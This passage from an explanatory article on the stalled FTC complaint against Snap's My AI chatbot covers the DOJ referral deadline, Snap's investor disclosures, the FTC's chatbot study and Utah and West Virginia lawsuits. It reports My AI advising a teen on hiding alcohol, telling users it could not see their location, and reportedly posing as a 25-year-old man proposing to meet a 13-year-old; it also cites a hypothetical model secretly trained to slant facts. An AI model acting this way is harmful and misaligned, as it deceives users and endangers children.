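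*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the FTC's example of a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its factual answers. Under the proposal, mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception, but misleading claims about how often they happen may. A company can also avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model is actually designed to do, though a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

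Free speech advocates made much the same argument against Ferguson that he had made against the Snap complaint. Techdirt wrote that what the FTC calls steering "is what the Supreme Court calls editing", and that the agency hadn't identified a single deceived consumer. It noted that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to judge the content of the news. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a language model has no neutral, unaltered state to return to, because making one useful requires developers to choose what counts as a good answer. They also objected that the FTC had singled out one side of a political debate by using "equity" as an example of a suspect goal.

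Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That would let Ferguson reconcile the two positions by saying that Section 5 forbids a company to lie about its chatbot but doesn't let the FTC punish the company for what the chatbot says. He had already taken a similar political line in his 2024 statement, where he blamed AI safety teams for the historically inaccurate pictures of popes and America's founders that Google's Gemini had produced.

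The reconciliation works only if the Snap complaint had no deception charge, or a bad one, and the public can't check that. Even then, the proposal has a First Amendment problem that the Snap case may not have had. The FTC would be targeting deliberate choices about what a model should say, and those are much closer to the editorial judgment in *Moody* than an unintended tip on hiding alcohol is. If the promise of accuracy is only implicit, the FTC would also have to infer that promise before it could call the answers misleading.

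The two cases also differ in what the FTC would have to prove. Under the proposal, it would have to show a gap between what a company led users to expect and what its model was designed to do. If the Snap complaint alleged unfairness, the FTC would have had to show likely injury to young people, and a disclosure might not have remedied that. Snap would be more honest if it disclosed that My AI sometimes helps children hide their drinking, but the chatbot would be no safer.

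The proposal creates another difficulty for a chatbot used by teenagers. If a 15-year-old asks how to hide the smell of alcohol and the model refuses, it has departed from the user's objective. The FTC would presumably not call the refusal deceptive, because most parents would expect it. But as PPC Land notes, the proposal doesn't precisely distinguish ordinary safety training from forbidden steering.

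## What happened to the complaint after the referral

The FTC Act gave the DOJ 45 days to act on the complaint. According to the text published by govinfo, that period begins when the Attorney General receives the FTC's written notice of the lawsuit it wants. If the notice arrived on 16 January 2025, the day of the vote, the period ended on 2 March. The outgoing administration would have had the first four days and the new one the rest.

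The exact deadline is uncertain because the FTC's public statement doesn't give the date the agency notified the DOJ. Even if the notice went out several weeks late, the deadline would still have fallen in the spring of 2025.

The DOJ can meet this timetable. It sued TikTok 45 days after the FTC announced its referral of that case in June 2024.

### What the deadline changes

If the DOJ doesn't sue within 45 days, the FTC may sue by itself but doesn't have to. The provision sets no deadline for that decision.

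The DOJ also doesn't have to explain why it hasn't filed a complaint. The same section of the Act does require the Attorney General to give the FTC written reasons for refusing to take to the Supreme Court a case that the FTC has litigated.

The Justice Department may have missed the deadline because its lawyers thought the case was weak, because its new leadership disliked it, or because nobody got round to it in the first weeks of a new administration. The missed deadline therefore does not show what the department thought of the complaint.

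### What Snap told its investors

Almost everything known about what happened to the complaint comes from Snap, which has to warn shareholders about legal risks. Its warnings became milder during 2025.

In early August, Snap told investors that My AI remained under scrutiny from US regulators (Swift, 2025, *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*). The company repeated its objections to the complaint and said it had continued to add safety and privacy protections to the chatbot. By November, it was telling investors that it had "no indication" that the FTC would go ahead (Swift, 2025, *Snap tells investors 'no indication' of FTC action over 'My AI' chatbot*).

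Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, filed in February 2026, gives the fullest account. It says that the DOJ did not act within the statutory time limit, "thereby returning the complaint to the FTC's jurisdiction". According to the report, the FTC had taken no further action, and Snap again had no indication that it would.

If the DOJ's time ran out in March 2025, the complaint had been back with the FTC for about five months when Snap gave its August warning. The missed deadline therefore can't by itself explain why Snap softened its wording between August and November. Snap's lawyers may have heard nothing for long enough to feel comfortable with the change, or someone at the FTC may have told them something, but no public information settles the question.

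Snap's account is probably accurate, because investors can sue a company that misleads them, and a false statement about what two federal agencies had done would be easy to expose. But "no indication" describes only what Snap knew, and Snap didn't claim that the FTC had closed the case. The same annual report warns that inquiries into the company's AI could still lead to fines, product restrictions or an order to retrain the AI.

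Neither agency appears to have confirmed Snap's account. In May 2026, the FTC's case page, *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant*, still listed only the commission's and Ferguson's statements from the day of the referral. There is no lawsuit behind the page, although its title implies one. The lack of news reveals little, because the FTC normally says nothing publicly about referrals.

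### A commissioner asks what happened

On 5 September 2025, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat who had backed the referral, said on CNBC, "We don't know what has happened to that complaint". She said people deserved answers, according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint*, a repost of CNBC's report. The DOJ didn't immediately respond to CNBC, and Snap declined to comment.

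If Snap's later account is right, the complaint had by then been back at the FTC, Slaughter's agency, for about half a year. She may not have known because President Trump had been trying to fire her since March, and an appeals court had allowed her to keep her post only that week. Later that month the Supreme Court let Trump remove her while it considered the case, so the FTC lost the only commissioner who was publicly pressing the question.

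Slaughter also pointed out that Trump had hosted technology executives for dinner at the White House the night before, while the press was reporting on chatbots' conversations with small children. The guests CNBC named were the heads of Google, Meta and Apple. Her quoted remarks contain no evidence that the dinner or any lobbying affected the Snap complaint.

### The FTC's study of chatbots

Six days after Slaughter's interview, on 11 September, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, including Snap, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A 6(b) order is a compulsory demand for information that the FTC uses to study an industry. The FTC asked about chatbots that act as companions, particularly what the companies do to measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. OpenAI and Alphabet both supply language models for My AI, according to Newsio, so the FTC can now question both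 Snap and its suppliers about the chatbot.

The study could show how often My AI gives teenagers harmful replies, which the 2023 tests couldn't. But it will end in a report about the industry, whereas a lawsuit could have led to a ruling on whether Snap broke the law in 2023. The report can't impose a fine or require changes to My AI, and Snap doesn't have to answer allegations before a judge.

The FTC has published no results yet. In a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, Ferguson said that data had started to arrive and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had kept the list of companies short so that the industry wouldn't change beyond recognition before the report came out.

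Ferguson also said he wanted to understand chatbots before suing anyone over them: "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." That is a reasonable policy for a new industry, but a weaker reason for not pursuing the Snap complaint, because the FTC apparently had the Snap file open for at least 18 months before the referral, and its staff had learned enough to draft a complaint. Ferguson could answer that one company's chatbot in 2023 is a poor guide to the industry in 2026, or that more study wouldn't fix a legal theory he considers wrong. MLex's article doesn't mention Snap, so it isn't clear whether he had the complaint in mind.

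He did describe the kind of case he would bring, in which the FTC finds out what consumers expect from chatbots and then judges whether companies' claims about them are false. Under him, the FTC has already settled with Workado, a company that allegedly exaggerated how well its software could detect AI-written text. A complaint that Snap had misled parents about My AI's safety could fit this approach. A complaint about the chatbot's bad advice would probably fit only if Snap had also made a false promise about it.

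The FTC has also gone beyond studying chatbots. In October 2026 it subpoenaed two AI developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and Snap wasn't one of the two companies. But the subpoenas suggest that Ferguson's FTC will investigate individual AI companies before it finishes its chatbot report.

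### The White House review of earlier investigations

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they didn't rest on legal theories that would unduly burden AI innovation. The Snap investigation fits that description well, since it began under the previous administration and concerned an AI product, and the current head of the FTC had already called the complaint an "affront to the Constitution".

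No public evidence shows that the review ended the complaint. Snap doesn't mention the review when it tells investors how the complaint returned to the FTC, and the FTC's page for the case doesn't mention it either. If the DOJ's deadline passed in March, the DOJ gave up the case months before the plan existed. At most, the review could have influenced what the FTC did after the complaint returned.

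The FTC deliberately reversed itself in the case of another AI company, Rytr, which sells a writing tool that people had used to generate fake reviews. The FTC imposed an order on Rytr in 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. In December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the agency set the order aside and said that its original complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation, according to MLex.

The Snap case is closely parallel to Rytr's, since Ferguson had opposed both. But Rytr was under a binding order, which the FTC had to act publicly to lift. The complaint against Snap had not been filed, so the FTC could drop that case without doing anything.

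### What Utah and West Virginia allege about My AI

States can sue Snap under their own consumer protection laws without asking the FTC or the DOJ. Ferguson seems content for them to sue other companies. He told MLex that he had "respect" for Florida's decision to sue OpenAI. At least two states, Utah and West Virginia, have made claims about My AI in lawsuits against Snap, and their complaints are public, unlike the FTC's.

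Utah was the first to sue Snap, filing in a state court in Salt Lake County with a complaint dated 30 June 2025 (Utah Division of Consumer Protection, *Complaint and Jury Demand*, 2025). Utah alleges that Snap didn't test My AI adequately before releasing it, that the chatbot could access users' locations even with Ghost Mode on, and that Snap shared users' data without properly telling them.

Snap responded by suing Utah officials in federal court, which dismissed the suit in March 2026. The dismissal didn't decide whether Utah's allegations about My AI are true, which is a question for the state court.

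West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Snap on 5 November 2026 in Kanawha County. The case is about much more than the chatbot. *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that the suit accuses Snap of failing to protect children from predators. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images. *McCuskey sues Snapchat for child safety, cites two deaths* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses Snap of hiding the risks of compulsive use and unsafe advice. None of this coverage links My AI to the two deaths.

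West Virginia's claims about My AI resemble Utah's. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) summarises them from the attorney general's announcement, which included no response from Snap.

West Virginia says that Snap released My AI to everyone after only a short period of testing, and that thousands of teenagers already had it through Snapchat+, which Snap called a way to "test new features at scale". The dates support the first claim, since Snap opened the chatbot to all users only 51 days after subscribers got it. Snap could correctly respond that those 51 days were the test and that it used them to improve its safeguards, but this also means that some of the testers were children, whose parents may not have known.

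The state cites the chats from the two tests of March 2023 as evidence of the result. It adds a third example, in which My AI reportedly denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. A chatbot can't turn up to a meeting, so the danger is that a child might come to treat such invitations as normal. This example is perhaps the most disturbing of the three, but the hardest to assess, because Bot Mutiny doesn't say who ran the test or what they typed first.

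To rule on the Ghost Mode claim, a court would have to decide what users could reasonably have thought the setting did. Snap offers it as a way to hide one's location from friends, and a user could switch it on and still let the app access the phone's location. Snap could therefore argue that Ghost Mode worked as described. But a parent who sees a child's phone in Ghost Mode might well assume that My AI can't find the child either, and My AI told some users that it had no access to their location.

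**Data sharing.** West Virginia says that Snap's privacy policy told users it didn't share their private communications with service providers. Snap told the UK regulator that My AI sent users' messages to OpenAI and some of them to Microsoft, which appears to contradict that policy. The argument will probably be about whether a chat with My AI counts as a "private communication" and what else Snap told users at the time.

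This may be the states' easiest claim to prove. A court can compare the privacy policy with records of where the messages went, without estimating how often My AI gave bad advice or deciding whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. It is also the claim closest to what the 2014 order forbids. If the allegation is true, Snap may have broken the order as well as state law. Whether the FTC made the same allegation is unknown, and the states' complaints can't be used to infer it because the states could have drawn on public press reports from 2023.

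The state cases could still bring out facts that the FTC's case would have revealed. States suing Snap can usually demand its documents, and its test results and chat records would show what the company knew before it gave My AI to teenagers. Much of that material might stay under seal, and a settlement could end a case before the public sees any of it.

### What the FTC can still do

The FTC still has all its main options. It could sue Snap in its own name for civil penalties if it believes Snap violated the 2014 order. It could also ask a federal court for an injunction, bring the case before its own administrative judge, or negotiate a settlement that adds rules about chatbots to the existing order. Or it could close the matter, with or without a public announcement.

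Any new case would need the support of a majority of participating commissioners. Only two commissioners, including Ferguson, voted on the FTC's AI proposal in July 2026. He would have to change his mind about the complaint or have staff rewrite it around a theory he accepts, such as false promises to parents.

An injunction gets harder to justify as time passes. The FTC would have to show that Snap is breaking the law or is about to, but the best-known evidence dates from My AI's first weeks, and Snap has changed the chatbot several times since. The agency would need new tests or recent chat records, and it may get some of those records from its own study.

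Civil penalties punish past violations, so old evidence is less of a problem, but federal law generally gives the government only five years from a violation to sue for them. For anything Snap did when it released My AI to subscribers, that period ends on 27 February 2028. For the general release, it ends on 19 April 2028, about 16 months from now. The limit applies to each violation separately, so the FTC could still pursue later violations after those dates. Snap and the FTC could also have agreed to suspend the time limit, as companies under investigation sometimes do, but neither has said so.

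If Ferguson publishes the chatbot report in 2027 as planned, the FTC will have between four and fifteen months left to seek penalties over the general release. If the study takes the usual five years, it will come out in 2030, long after the deadline. A change of president would also come too late for the case, since the next term begins in January 2029, nine months after the deadline.
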